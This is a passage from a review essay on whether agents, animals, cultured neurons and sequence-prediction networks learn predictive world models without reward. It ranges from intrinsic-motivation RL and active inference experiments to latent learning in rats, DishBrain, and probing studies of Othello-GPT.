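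The second test was Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, with a small image as the only input. The agents had five million steps, and the best reached 51% of the supervised agent's score. A simple reward for prediction error did particularly well. Many of the entropy and competency objectives, which had beaten random exploration on the control tasks, were no better than random moves in Craftax. Keller and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the structure of the game, since their agents coped with images elsewhere. Making a stone pickaxe, for instance, requires a series of earlier steps in the right order.

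### Using the model for another task

A stricter test is whether one model can support several tasks with different rewards. Keller and colleagues let agents explore an environment designed for teaching a walking figure to stand, then used the same experience to train policies for standing, walking and running. For comparison, they also trained the three policies on experience from an agent that had been learning to stand. With joint readings as input, the best models built through intrinsic motivation supported all three tasks about as well as direct training on each one, and the same was true with images. R2-Dreamer did well with joint readings, while DreamerV3 was better with images when paired with curiosity or entropy. Competency objectives did much worse with images.

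Transfer was less consistent in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm explored for a million steps. With one curiosity objective, the agent succeeded every time at a microwave task. No objective led to success with the hinged cabinet, and only one led to any success with the bottom burner (20%), although all these objects were in the same room and obeyed the same physics.

Keller and colleagues then discarded everything specific to a task and let the agents practise, training a new policy in the existing world model and letting the task reward adjust the model from then on. In Craftax, the best agent scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch. The agent trained from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, roughly six times as many.

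That factor leaves out the five million steps of exploration. For a single task, training on the reward from the start would have taken fewer steps in total. Exploring first is worthwhile only if one model serves several tasks, or if practice at the task uses far more resources than exploration. The agent also kept its records from exploration, so the world model may not account for all of the improvement.

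Keller and colleagues also varied how long the new policy trained inside the world model before it acted in the real environment. For the walking figure, more of this training improved both the first attempt and later learning. In Craftax, increasing it from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the first attempt but made later learning worse, and 500,000 updates made later learning much worse without improving the first attempt further. They suggest that the model predicts familiar situations well but predicts poorly the ones the agent would need to reach next, so a policy that trains in it for too long becomes too specialized in the situations the model already covers.

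### Active inference agents with little or no reward

Expected free energy includes a term for information gain, so active inference agents ought to be well suited to learning a world model without reward. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) tested this idea beyond small grids in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*. Their agent trains a group of neural networks to predict the next state and another network to predict reward. To choose an action, it samples 700 action sequences of up to 30 steps, scores them, keeps the best 70, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this seven times. A sequence scores higher if its predicted rewards are closer to the preferred ones and if the agent would learn more about its model by following it. The agent uses disagreement among the networks to measure how much it would learn.

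In the mountain-car problem, where the only reward is at the top of the hill, the agent explored widely and solved the task within a single trial. Reward is also rare in the task of catching a ball in a cup, but there the agent did no better than agents without the information term, probably because random movements are enough to solve it. The agent also learned to make a simulated cheetah run and flip from far less experience than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In all of these tasks, however, it received the environment's reward as an observation, and its preference was a bell curve centred on the highest reward available.

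Only one test had no reward. In that test, a four-legged robot covered much more of a maze in 35 episodes than a robot that moved at random, which is good evidence that the information term directs exploration. But Tschantz and colleagues compared the robot only with random movement and gave it no task afterwards, so the test doesn't show whether its model would have been useful.

In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024) tested the later stage as well, in a much smaller world. Their agent lives on a 3 × 3 grid and senses only the strength of a smell, from 0 to 3, so several squares seem identical. Its memory is a graph with three copies of each smell, and it has to learn to use different copies for squares that smell the same. At each step it predicts which copy comes next. When a run of correct predictions ends, the agent strengthens the links it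 used, in proportion to how many correct predictions each one led to. In a run of five, the first link gains five units and the last gains one. This intrinsic reward trains the world model, not the policy.

Pazem and colleagues gave some agents a target from the start and let others wander first without one. Those with a target learned faster. On average, they could predict 65 steps in a row after 17,500 episodes, while the others needed 28,000. But pursuing a target left gaps in their models, and when both groups were tested with random moves, the agents that had wandered first had the more reliable models. When agents could keep track of several possible locations at once, those that had wandered first and whose models had converged predicted 76 steps in a row, out of at most 80. The middle half of the agents with a target predicted between 47 and 73.

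The researchers then asked agents to find the strongest smell, in one corner, or the weakest, in the opposite corner. They changed only the preference distribution and allowed no further exploration. Agents whose models had converged took near-optimal routes to both corners. This is a clear case of one learned model being used for opposite goals, but the world had only nine squares and the result excludes agents that failed to learn.

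The agent wandered because Pazem and colleagues had it seek high expected free energy instead of minimising it. They had set its preferences during this phase to match the model's own average predictions, so minimising expected free energy would have kept the agent where it could predict most easily, as in the dark room.

They call the resulting quantity information gain, but it measures how much the effect of one action differs from the average effect of all the actions. In the middle of the grid, four moves lead to four different squares, so each move scores ln 4, or 1.39 nats, even for an agent that knows the grid perfectly. This fits their observation that the score levelled off early in training whether or not the model was accurate. The agents were seeking places where different actions had different effects, which happened to produce useful data.

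In another experiment, a built-in evaluator replaced reward. Li hid the reward in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and trained an agent on a fixed internal formula that counts shrinking prediction errors as good and lasting or growing ones as bad. This agent averaged 243 points, while one rewarded for prediction error averaged 81. In Taxi, a game about collecting and delivering passengers, the agent trained on the formula succeeded 99.9% of the time. In a separate check, Li reversed the formula's sign, and none of the actions it had ranked highest remained at the top. Although the agent received no external reward, the formula gave it a firm preference for returning to a predictable state.

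### Free energy against reward in the same agent

These studies use different architectures, which makes it hard to tell what the free-energy objective contributes. Champion, Grześ and colleagues held the architecture constant in *Deconstructing deep active inference*. Their agent sees images of a shape and has to move it to the bottom left if it is a square, or to the bottom right if it is an ellipse or a heart. One network compresses the image, one reconstructs it, one predicts the effect of each action, and a fourth, the critic, scores the actions. They trained one version of the critic on reward alone and another on expected free energy, which contained the same reward plus an information term, so both versions used reward.

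The table gives the final scores. The researchers multiplied the reward by different weights, which makes the information term matter less. They also tried a larger critic because the original predicted very large numbers poorly.

| Weight on reward | Reward only | Expected free energy | Reward only, larger critic | Expected free energy, larger critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.02 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
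| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

With equal weights, the free-energy agent failed completely because it moved the shape down almost every time. The agent scores more the closer a shape is to its proper corner when it crosses the bottom edge, and loses points if the shape crosses on the wrong side. Shapes appear on the left as often as on the right, so always moving down scored zero on average, while repeating any other move used up the time limit and lost a point. In a separate run, the researchers trained the critic on reward for 200,000 steps and then added the information term at 1% of its strength, which still sharply reduced the agent's reward.

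The cause was how the agent calculated the information term. In the formula given earlier, an action gets a better score if its outcome is likely to change the agent's beliefs. Calculating this term requires averaging over the states that the new observation supports. Champion and colleagues used an approximation, which they describe as typical of deep active inference, that averages over the states the agent predicted beforehand. This reverses the sign, so actions get a worse score if their outcome changes the agent's beliefs. An agent that always moves the shape down soon predicts the result very well, so it has no reason to try anything else.

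The experiment is therefore strong evidence against this approximation, but we can learn little from it about curiosity in general. Tschantz and colleagues estimated information gain from disagreement among networks, and their agent did explore. Champion and colleagues conclude that the right form of the term for deep networks is still unresolved.

### How much depends on the way the agent explores

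Champion and colleagues also trained a version of their agent that had no critic and moved at random. It learned to predict a sequence of images from the first image and the actions that followed, but it scored badly, as expected from random moves. In an environment this simple, an agent can learn a world model without reward or curiosity, because random moves take the shape everywhere. Similarly, on Pazem and colleagues' grid, agents that moved at random during training could predict about 60 steps in a row, while the best of the other agents could predict 69. Part of that gap may exist only because the other agents favoured moves that were easier to predict.

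An intrinsic objective matters more when random moves leave much of the environment unseen, as in the corridor with 20 doors. In Craftax, the clearest experimental case, the choice of objective determined whether the agent learned half of what the supervised agent could do or gained nothing over random exploration. The best objective for later practice was Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty relative to the agent's recent steps by novelty relative to everything it has seen.

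More elaborate objectives did not reliably outperform simpler ones. Keller and colleagues measured the benefit to later learning as a percentage of the supervised agent's score, averaged over nine combinations of task, sensors and model. Plain prediction error gave a gain of 17.7%, while two more complicated versions gave 12.8% and 0.8%. Disagreement gave 19.8%, and two refinements of it gave less. Never Give Up was an exception, with 23.8% against 20.1% for the simpler method it builds on.

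Keller and colleagues rank curiosity as the strongest family overall, but their comparison somewhat favours it. They judged each family by its four best members, which they chose using the same results. They had nine curiosity objectives to choose from but only four entropy objectives, so they had to include the weakest entropy objective. One entropy objective, Proto-RL, had an average gain of 25.8%, higher than any of the curiosity objectives just mentioned.

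These experiments also separate exploration from the use of what was learned more clearly than is usual in life. The agents return to a starting point after each episode, and the researchers decide when exploration ends and the task begins. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should be able to acquire knowledge before any reward makes it useful and apply it later in the same uninterrupted lifetime. This is one of ten abilities and conditions they list for agents that never stop learning, and they know of no published test in which a single agent has met all ten.

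## Do animals, people and cultured neurons learn predictive models without reward?

Psychologists studied exploration without reward long before engineers did. In the 1920s and 1930s they let hungry rats explore mazes without food, put food at the end of the maze some days later, and watched how the rats' behaviour changed. Researchers have since looked for learning without reward in people and in neurons grown in a dish. In each case, it is hard to be sure that the learner had no incentive.

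### Rats that learned a maze before they found food

Most psychologists of Edward Tolman's time thought that animals learn by strengthening links between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favourite comparison, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. In the best-known version of this theory, reward strengthens the links, so a rat repeats the turns that led it to food and learns nothing if it finds none. Tolman argued instead that rats form expectations about what leads where.

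Hugh Blodgett published an early test in 1929. He ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day, another from the third day and another from the seventh. The rats in the two delayed groups kept entering blind alleys until they first found food, and right after that their errors fell sharply.

Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a larger version in 1930, which *Tell me why* recounts. Rats that found food every day improved steadily, while rats that never found any improved little. Another group found no food for ten days, then found it on the eleventh. These rats soon caught up with those that had found food every day, and became slightly faster.

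The speed of the change is the main evidence that the rats had already learned the layout. On the eleventh day, a rat reached the food after a run full of wrong turns. If the food had only strengthened whatever the rat had just done, it would have strengthened the wrong turns too. The rat probably already knew which alleys were blind and now had a reason to avoid them. Psychologists call this kind of learning latent learning.

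The rats learned the maze without food, but they still had preferences, and the maze contained other incentives. Even the rats that never found food improved a little, which *Tell me why* attributes to the small reward of getting out of the maze. The rats that found food on the eleventh day had received that same reward for ten days. A defender of the reward theory can therefore say that a weak reward is enough for learning, and that a strong one is needed only to make the rat hurry. The defender can then keep the claim that learning needs reward, but has to accept Tolman's point that a rat can know much more than its behaviour shows. Rats may also find new alleys interesting, which would be an intrinsic reward.

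The design of the maze may also have contributed to the rats' learning. Tolman fitted his mazes with doors that stopped rats from turning back, which also pushed them towards the end. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* reports that Daub tested the effect of such doors and found latent learning whatever the structure of the maze.

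The rats' experience before the reward arrives makes more difference. Karn and Munn compared five groups of rats in another type of maze. One group had no experience of the maze before the rewarded trials. Two groups only got used to being confined. Another group explored the maze for five days, in trials that ended when the rat reached the empty spot where food would later appear. The type of experience significantly affected how the rats learned once there was a reward.

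A successor representation could explain this. It is a table of how often an animal can expect to reach each place from every other place if it keeps behaving as it has. Suppose an exploring rat turns left at a junction 80% of the time, and food worth 1 then appears on the right. Using the table, the rat would value the junction at only 0.2, although turning right would always lead to the food. So at an earlier fork, it might choose a different corridor where it expects 0.5. A rat that had learned the transition function would know that the junction is worth 1. Both rats have learned something predictive without food, but only the transition function is a world model in the narrow sense, because the table mixes the layout of the maze with the rat's habits.

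Tolman's claim that rats have a "cognitive map" needs stronger evidence than latent learning, such as a rat taking a short cut it has never used. In the 1940s, he and his colleagues looked for this with the sunburst maze. They trained 56 rats to cross a platform and follow a runway with several right-angled turns to a reward, then blocked the runway and offered new paths leading in other directions. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of this experiment and its successors, found poor replicability and little evidence of short cuts. In the original experiment, the only light in the room was a lamp behind the reward, so a rat that chose the path toward the reward may have been heading for the light. Latent learning does not depend on this result, since a rat can learn which alleys are blind without knowing directions and distances.

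### Do people pay for information?

If rats explore because new alleys interest them, how strongly does that interest influence their choices compared with food? Researchers can estimate this kind of trade-off in people by fitting rival models to individual choices. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) did so in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, with 25 participants who each played 120 rounds of a game while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity.

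The participants earned more money the more apples they collected. A safe path always gave 6 apples. A risky path gave between 0 and 12, with an average of 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one. The context changed at random from round to round. In some rounds, a participant could give up one apple to learn the context before choosing a path.

Zhang and colleagues fitted three models to each participant's choices. The active inference model had five adjustable parameters. Three of them were weights on reward, on information about the current context and on information about the odds. A reinforcement learning model without a model of the environment had two parameters, and one with such a model had three. They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion,

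BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the probability that the fitted model gives to the participant's actual choices. A lower score is better. If each round counts as one observation, every extra parameter costs ln 120, or 4.8 points, so the active inference model started 14.4 points behind the simplest model and 9.6 behind the other. It still came out best, although the text of the paper ranks the models without stating the size of the difference.

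The participants nearly always gave up an apple for the information when they could, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of exploration that active inference captures well. But asking also yields the most apples on average. Someone who never asks averages 6 apples a round on either path. Someone who asks, then takes the risky path only in the good context, averages (9.6 + 6)/2 − 1 = 6.8. A participant who had learned these two averages and had no curiosity would therefore ask every time, like the T-maze agent that visited the cue because it led to food.

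The bad context provides better evidence of curiosity. Participants who knew they were in it still tried the risky path, especially in early rounds, although they lost 3.6 apples on average by doing so. Some kept trying it late in the game, which the active inference model did not reproduce. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these participants had forgotten the odds and wanted to check them.

The comparison also gave active inference an advantage, because neither reinforcement learning model had a weight for information. A reinforcement learning model with an information bonus might have fitted just as well. By fitting separate weights, Zhang and colleagues also gave up the fixed relative weighting of information and preference that distinguishes standard expected free energy from such a bonus. In the recordings, activity in several frontal regions followed expected free energy more closely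 than reward value alone, but expected free energy includes reward value, and only some of the correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The study supports the view that people value information, but it can't show that they learn without reward, because the participants were earning money throughout.

### Cultured neurons without feedback

Neurons in a dish don't need food or money, so they might allow a cleaner test of learning without reward. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) grew cortical neurons from rat embryos on a grid of 64 electrodes and stimulated them through 32 of the electrodes. Two hidden sources, each switching on or off at random every second, controlled the pulses. Half of the 32 electrodes copied source 1 with 75% probability and source 2 with 25%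 probability. The probabilities were reversed for the other half.

The task resembles telling two voices apart at a noisy party. When either source is on alone, an average of 16 electrodes deliver a pulse. A neuron that responds only to total stimulation can't distinguish the sources, so the neurons have to become sensitive to which electrodes are active.

The researchers ran 100 sessions over about 14 hours, each with 256 seconds of stimulation and about four minutes of rest. The neurons received no signal of success or failure, and their activity did not affect later stimulation. Even so, neurons at some electrodes came to respond mainly to source 1 and neurons at others mainly to source 2. Many changes in the strength of connections between neurons depend on NMDA receptors, and a drug that blocks these receptors partly prevented the neurons from specializing in this way.

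Isomura and colleagues then asked whether the free energy principle could predict the changes:

1. They grouped the recording electrodes by which source they preferred and averaged the responses of each group. This let them describe the culture as a simple network with 32 inputs and two outputs.
2. Using only the first ten sessions, they estimated the firing thresholds of the two outputs and the starting strengths of the connections.
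3. They derived a learning rule by minimising the variational free energy of this network. A connection strengthens when its input and output are active together, and a correction keeps it from growing without limit.
4. They ran the network through sessions 11 to 100 without any further recordings and compared the result with what the cultures had done.

In 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connections stayed below 4%, and Isomura and colleagues report that they could predict more than 80% of the responses in the last session. The 4% is a squared error divided by the squared size of the connections, so its square root gives a typical discrepancy of up to 20% of their size. That is still good for a forecast over 90 sessions.

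But the researchers calculated the "observed" connection strengths rather than measuring them directly. They applied the same equation to the recorded responses as to the predicted ones, so the two successes are not independent. They also sorted the electrodes into groups by average preference over all 100 sessions, so data from the later sessions helped define the groups whose later behaviour the model was predicting. Of the 30 experiments, 23 came from an earlier study, *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (2015), which had already reported that connections within each group grew stronger while those between groups tended to weaken.

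In another test, the researchers used one drug to make the cultured neurons fire more and another to make them fire less. Both impaired learning. A simulated network failed in a similar way when it was given a prior belief that each source was on 80% or 20% of the time, instead of the true 50%. These results fit the researchers' proposal that a neuron's firing threshold encodes a prior belief, but many other models would also predict that neurons learn badly when they are too excitable or not excitable enough.

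Isomura and colleagues accept that the free energy principle can describe almost any data, so their experiment tested a particular network with a particular learning rule rather than the principle itself. A neuroscientist could accept the rule, which is a standard type, without interpreting it in terms of beliefs. To find out whether that interpretation adds anything, we would need to fit rival learning rules to the same ten sessions and compare the results.

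This is the clearest case in this section of learning without reward. The neurons learned a generative model, but they could not act. The sources also switched at random, so knowing their present state did not help predict the next one, and there were no dynamics for a world model to capture.

### Neurons that controlled a paddle

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that lets a culture of mouse or human cortical cells control the paddle in a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes stimulate the culture to signal where the ball is. The location of the pulses indicates the ball's height, and their rate, from 4 to 40 per second, indicates its distance. Activity in some regions of the culture moves the paddle up, and activity in others moves it down.

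After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same regular burst of pulses for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received unpredictable stimulation for four seconds, and the ball then started moving in a random direction. If neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, as the free energy principle implies, they should learn to hit the ball.

The researchers compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining 15 and reported the changes as t values. Dividing each t value by the square root of the number of sessions gives a rough effect size, in standard deviations of the change across sessions.

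| Change during the session | Mouse cells: t | Mouse cells: effect size | Human cells: t | Human cells: effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer rallies on average | 6.15 | 0.61 | 10.44 | 0.89 |
| Fewer serves missed outright | 2.67 | 0.27 | 5.95 | 0.51 |
| More rallies of over three hits | 5.55 | 0.55 | 10.38 | 0.88 |

These are moderate to large effects, but they come from 101 sessions with only nine mouse cultures and 138 sessions with eleven human ones. Sessions with the same culture are not independent, so the p values, some as low as 10⁻¹⁹, overstate the certainty. The human cultures also started worse than the controls, so part of their improvement was catching up. By the later period, though, both types of culture had longer average rallies than every control group.

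The three main controls were chips with liquid but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving any information about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. None of them improved. The simulated paddle moved more than any other but hit the ball no more often than the other controls, so more movement alone doesn't explain the cultures' improvement. Kidney cells, which don't fire, showed no learning either.

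Kagan and colleagues found no robust learning from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start over in each session. Better play within a session is not direct evidence that a culture has a predictive model. An experimenter would have to test what the culture predicts, for example by changing the ball's path halfway and looking for a response to the violated prediction.

### Was the noise a punishment?

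*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) argues that reinforcement learning cannot explain the result because nobody knows what a dish of neurons finds rewarding, whereas the free energy principle implies that the neurons find surprise aversive. But in psychology, a punishment is any consequence that makes the behaviour before it less frequent, so an experimenter doesn't need to know in advance what the neurons like. If noise after a miss makes misses rarer, the noise is a punishment by this definition, whether or not it works by being surprising.

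The feedback also resembles a reward signal because a computer judged each attempt by a rule that the researchers had chosen, and sent one signal for success and another for failure. These pulses carried the same information as a reward of 1 or 0. The abstract of the 2023 paper describes such cultures as learning without reward or reinforcement. The abstract of the version published in 2025, *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior*, omits this phrase.

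To test the theory, an experiment has to show that unpredictability itself drives the learning, but the two types of feedback also differed in rate and duration. A hit brought 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second, and a miss brought 5 pulses per second for four seconds. Kagan and colleagues mention that the regular pulses might stabilise connections and the random ones might disrupt them. Patterns of activity that produced hits would then tend to survive while those that led to misses would break up, so the culture would gradually play better without predicting anything.

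A second experiment, with 486 sessions, provides a little more evidence. Some cultures received the usual feedback. For others, the researchers replaced the feedback with silence, after which the ball restarted in a random direction. For the rest, a missed ball bounced back and the game continued. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly over the session. In the later period, the cultures with silent feedback also did better than those with no feedback, but by a smaller margin than the cultures with the usual feedback.

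Silence is an awkward case for the theory because it is the easiest thing to predict. A culture that only avoided surprise from moment to moment might be expected to seek silence by missing the ball, a version of the dark-room problem. Kagan and colleagues reasonably reply that the random restart still makes a miss less predictable than a hit. The silent condition's partial success shows that play could improve without the noise. But silence also interrupts the game, so the cultures may have responded to the interruption instead of the uncertain restart.

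Kagan and colleagues also measured the entropy of the cultures' neural activity as a proxy for surprise. As they had predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after random stimulation. But it rose even more after silence, although the cultures learned less from silence than from random stimulation. The entropy of a culture's activity is also a different quantity from the surprise of its input under a model, and the researchers acknowledge that the two need not match. They call these results supportive but not conclusive.

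A better test would match the number, rate and duration of pulses for both outcomes and vary only whether their pattern was predictable. The experimenters could then swap the signals, so that hits brought noise and misses brought a regular pattern. If the cultures learn because of unpredictability, they should then learn to miss. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares how quickly DishBrain cultures and deep reinforcement learning algorithms learn, but this doesn't show which property of the feedback the neurons respond to.

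### The dispute over "sentience"

The word "sentience" in the title of the DishBrain paper caused more controversy than the data did. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and 28 colleagues (2023) dispute the paper's central claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. In a comment for the Science Media Centre, Tara Spires-Jones welcomed the work but described the cultures' behaviour as simple circuit responses.

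Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. In their reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023), they say they meant the word in a modest, technical sense, just as the same theory uses "surprise" and "belief" in technical senses. They recommend that papers include glossaries, and concede that their introduction left out some of the earlier work that the critics listed.

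*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* notes that some writers use "sentience" to mean only responsiveness, while others use it to mean conscious experience that feels good or bad. The DishBrain results are evidence only about responsiveness. Defining the term can prevent confusion among specialists, but most people who read a headline about sentient neurons will assume the word refers to feelings.

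The choice of words also has ethical consequences. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue in *Playing Brains* that DishBrain's design may risk causing artificial suffering if we accept its creators' assumptions. If unpredictable stimulation is aversive to neurons, the experiment works by repeatedly exposing them to it. But evidence that the neurons learn to avoid it would not show that they feel anything.

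### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Friston and colleagues try to clarify the terms by distinguishing three kinds of behaviour. A reactive agent responds to the present without anticipating what its actions will lead to. A thermostat is reactive, and so is a Q-learning agent that looks up the best action in a table. A sentient agent, as they define it, chooses actions based on their predicted sensory consequences, as an agent does when it minimises expected free energy. An intentional agent also aims for a particular future state. They suggest that insects might be sentient but not intentional, and that mammals might be both.

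In their model, an intentional agent reasons backwards from the intended state. It lists every state from which one move would reach the intended state, then every state from which one move would reach those, and so on until it gets to its present state. The model adds a large penalty, H, to any move that leaves this chain, so the probability of an action depends on e^(−G−H) instead of e^(−G). The calculation takes little compute because the agent only has to know which moves are possible.

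They tested this on 100 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving objects between pegs. The objects here were coloured balls, with 360 possible arrangements. Both agents looked one move ahead. The agent that merely preferred outcomes resembling the target failed whenever the solution took five or more moves. The agent that reasoned backwards from the target solved every puzzle.

They also simulated the Pong experiment. A miss filled all of the agent's sensory channels with random input, and the agent had no preference for hitting the ball. After about a minute of simulated time, it had learned that certain states produce unpredictable input. It began to avoid them, which led to rallies of up to seven hits. On a wider and shallower court, where it had to move earlier, its rallies never exceeded four hits. When the researchers gave the agent the intended states of the paddle meeting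 the ball, it played fluently on this court within three minutes.

Friston and colleagues conclude that the real cultures may be sentient but not intentional, because they produced short rallies and never the sustained play of the intentional agent. The short rallies are compatible with planning but don't establish it. The researchers did not simulate a reactive Pong player, and keeping patterns that happen to work might also produce short rallies. Poor play alone doesn't rule out an intention either, because a culture that senses the ball through eight electrodes could fail for many other reasons.

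The simulated agent also started with a model that contained a loop of 40 states in a fixed order and three possible paddle movements. It had to learn only what each combination of state and movement looked like. The simulation therefore can't show that a culture learns the game's transitions for itself.

"Intentional", like "sentient", is a technical term here. Friston and colleagues write that a baby could not, by definition, act intentionally, because it lacks a precise model of the hidden states of its world. In their simulations, the researchers supply the intention and compare doing so to telling a child what is expected of her. The two Pong players learn about the game in the same way, and one pursues hits because its program lists them as the states to reach.

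## How can one tell that a system has learned a world model?

Longer rallies could not show whether the neurons in a dish predicted anything about the ball. Good performance leaves the same doubt about artificial networks, but researchers can record everything that happens inside a network, change it and run the network again. Much of this work uses networks trained only to predict sequences, such as the moves of a board game. These networks get no reward for playing well. Researchers know the true rules, so they can compare those rules with what the network has learned.

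### Low error on new sequences

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses in a line. Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learned to predict the next square from games recorded as lists of squares, without any information about the rules or the board.

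After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with one particular opening move. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

Low error on new data shows that a network has done more than store its training sequences, but not that it keeps track of the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. A predictor that correctly identifies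 every legal move in every position must have recovered the rules, but one that is nearly always right may have learned almost nothing about them.

High error is also hard to interpret, because a network that performs the task badly may still have a good model and use it unreliably.

### Reading the state from a network's activations

A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. For Othello-GPT, the probe predicted from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the probe's lowest error across all layers, measured on positions that were not used to train it.

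| Type of probe | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| With a hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is an important control because even random weights preserve some information about the moves, so a powerful probe might reconstruct part of the board by itself. Here it couldn't, so the drop to 1.7% came from what Othello-GPT had learned.

The linear probe's apparently negative result, 20.4%, depended on how the researchers had described the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the same network does represent the board linearly, but in terms of whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. So when a probe fails, the network may still represent the state in a form that the probe was not designed to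 find.

Another worry is that a probe may learn the board from its own labelled training examples. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board without labels, with up to 99% accuracy. The models had also learned similar features, which makes it less likely that the board came from the probe.

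A successful probe shows that information about the state is present, but not that the network uses it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition that requires both. Under this definition, a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner using a camera uses a world model if it converts the image into a simplified state, such as a position on a floor plan, and computes the motor commands from that state. The paper adds conditions to rule out cases in which this structure follows trivially from the data or the task. It leaves the effects of actions to future work, so a network could meet the definition without having a transition function, which a world model in the narrow sense requires.

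### Changing the state inside the network

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board state encoded in its activations, Li and colleagues altered those activations until the probe classified one disc as black instead of white. The network's predictions changed to fit the legal moves on the altered board, even though its input moves were the same. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone provides, because it shows that the encoded board state helps determine the output.

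Richens and colleagues warn of circular reasoning, because assuming that an agent will respond sensibly to every such change comes close to assuming that it has a causal model of its world. The objection is sound against an argument that assumes a sensible response, but in the Othello experiment the researchers measured the response.

An intervention may have no effect because the researchers changed the wrong thing. Researchers studying Othello-GPT had to edit every layer from a chosen point upwards. Otherwise, later layers restored part of the original board from information that the edit had missed.

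### Taxi routes and a hidden street map

Vafa and colleagues (2024) also tested whether accurate predictors have a coherent model. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each route listed the start, the destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "south-east". One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

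Vafa and colleagues added two tests to the usual ones. In the compression test, the network should accept the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test uses two routes that lead to different places. If a continuation is legal after only one of them, the network should accept it after that route and reject it after the other. A perfect map would score 1 on both tests. The last column of the table gives the share of routes that were valid when the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

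| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection found by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Shortest, perturbed | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

In the first two columns, all three networks appear to have learned the city (the 100% figures are rounded). In the other columns, the two trained on shortest routes could hardly cope with anything unusual. The random-walk network did much better, but the share of its routes that were valid fell to 51% when detours affected three-quarters of its turns. When the researchers drew a map from the routes it generated, the map had physically impossible streets. A map drawn from true routes, with errors added at the same rate, looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network's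 own map was incoherent.

Language models of the time showed a similar gap. GPT-4 solved every test puzzle about seating three people but scored only 0.21 on compression. In Othello, a network trained on championship games did badly on both new measures, while one trained on random games did well.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the random-walk taxi network by studying its internal activations and came to a different conclusion. They represented each intersection by the network's average activations when the taxi was there, minus the overall average. From these patterns they could identify 99.6% of intersections at least 90% of the time. They then replaced the pattern for the taxi's current position with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. In 200 test cases, the network's next move was right for the new position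 93% of the time. The rate was 8% when they inserted a random intersection and zero when they changed nothing. When they used patterns from a trained probe instead, the highest rate was 59%, which also suggests that a weak effect can come from the method.

They also tested for a transition function by inserting an intersection, giving the network a move and checking which intersection's pattern grew the most. It was the correct next intersection for 77% of streets. This is direct evidence that the network learned a world model in the narrow sense, though an imperfect one.

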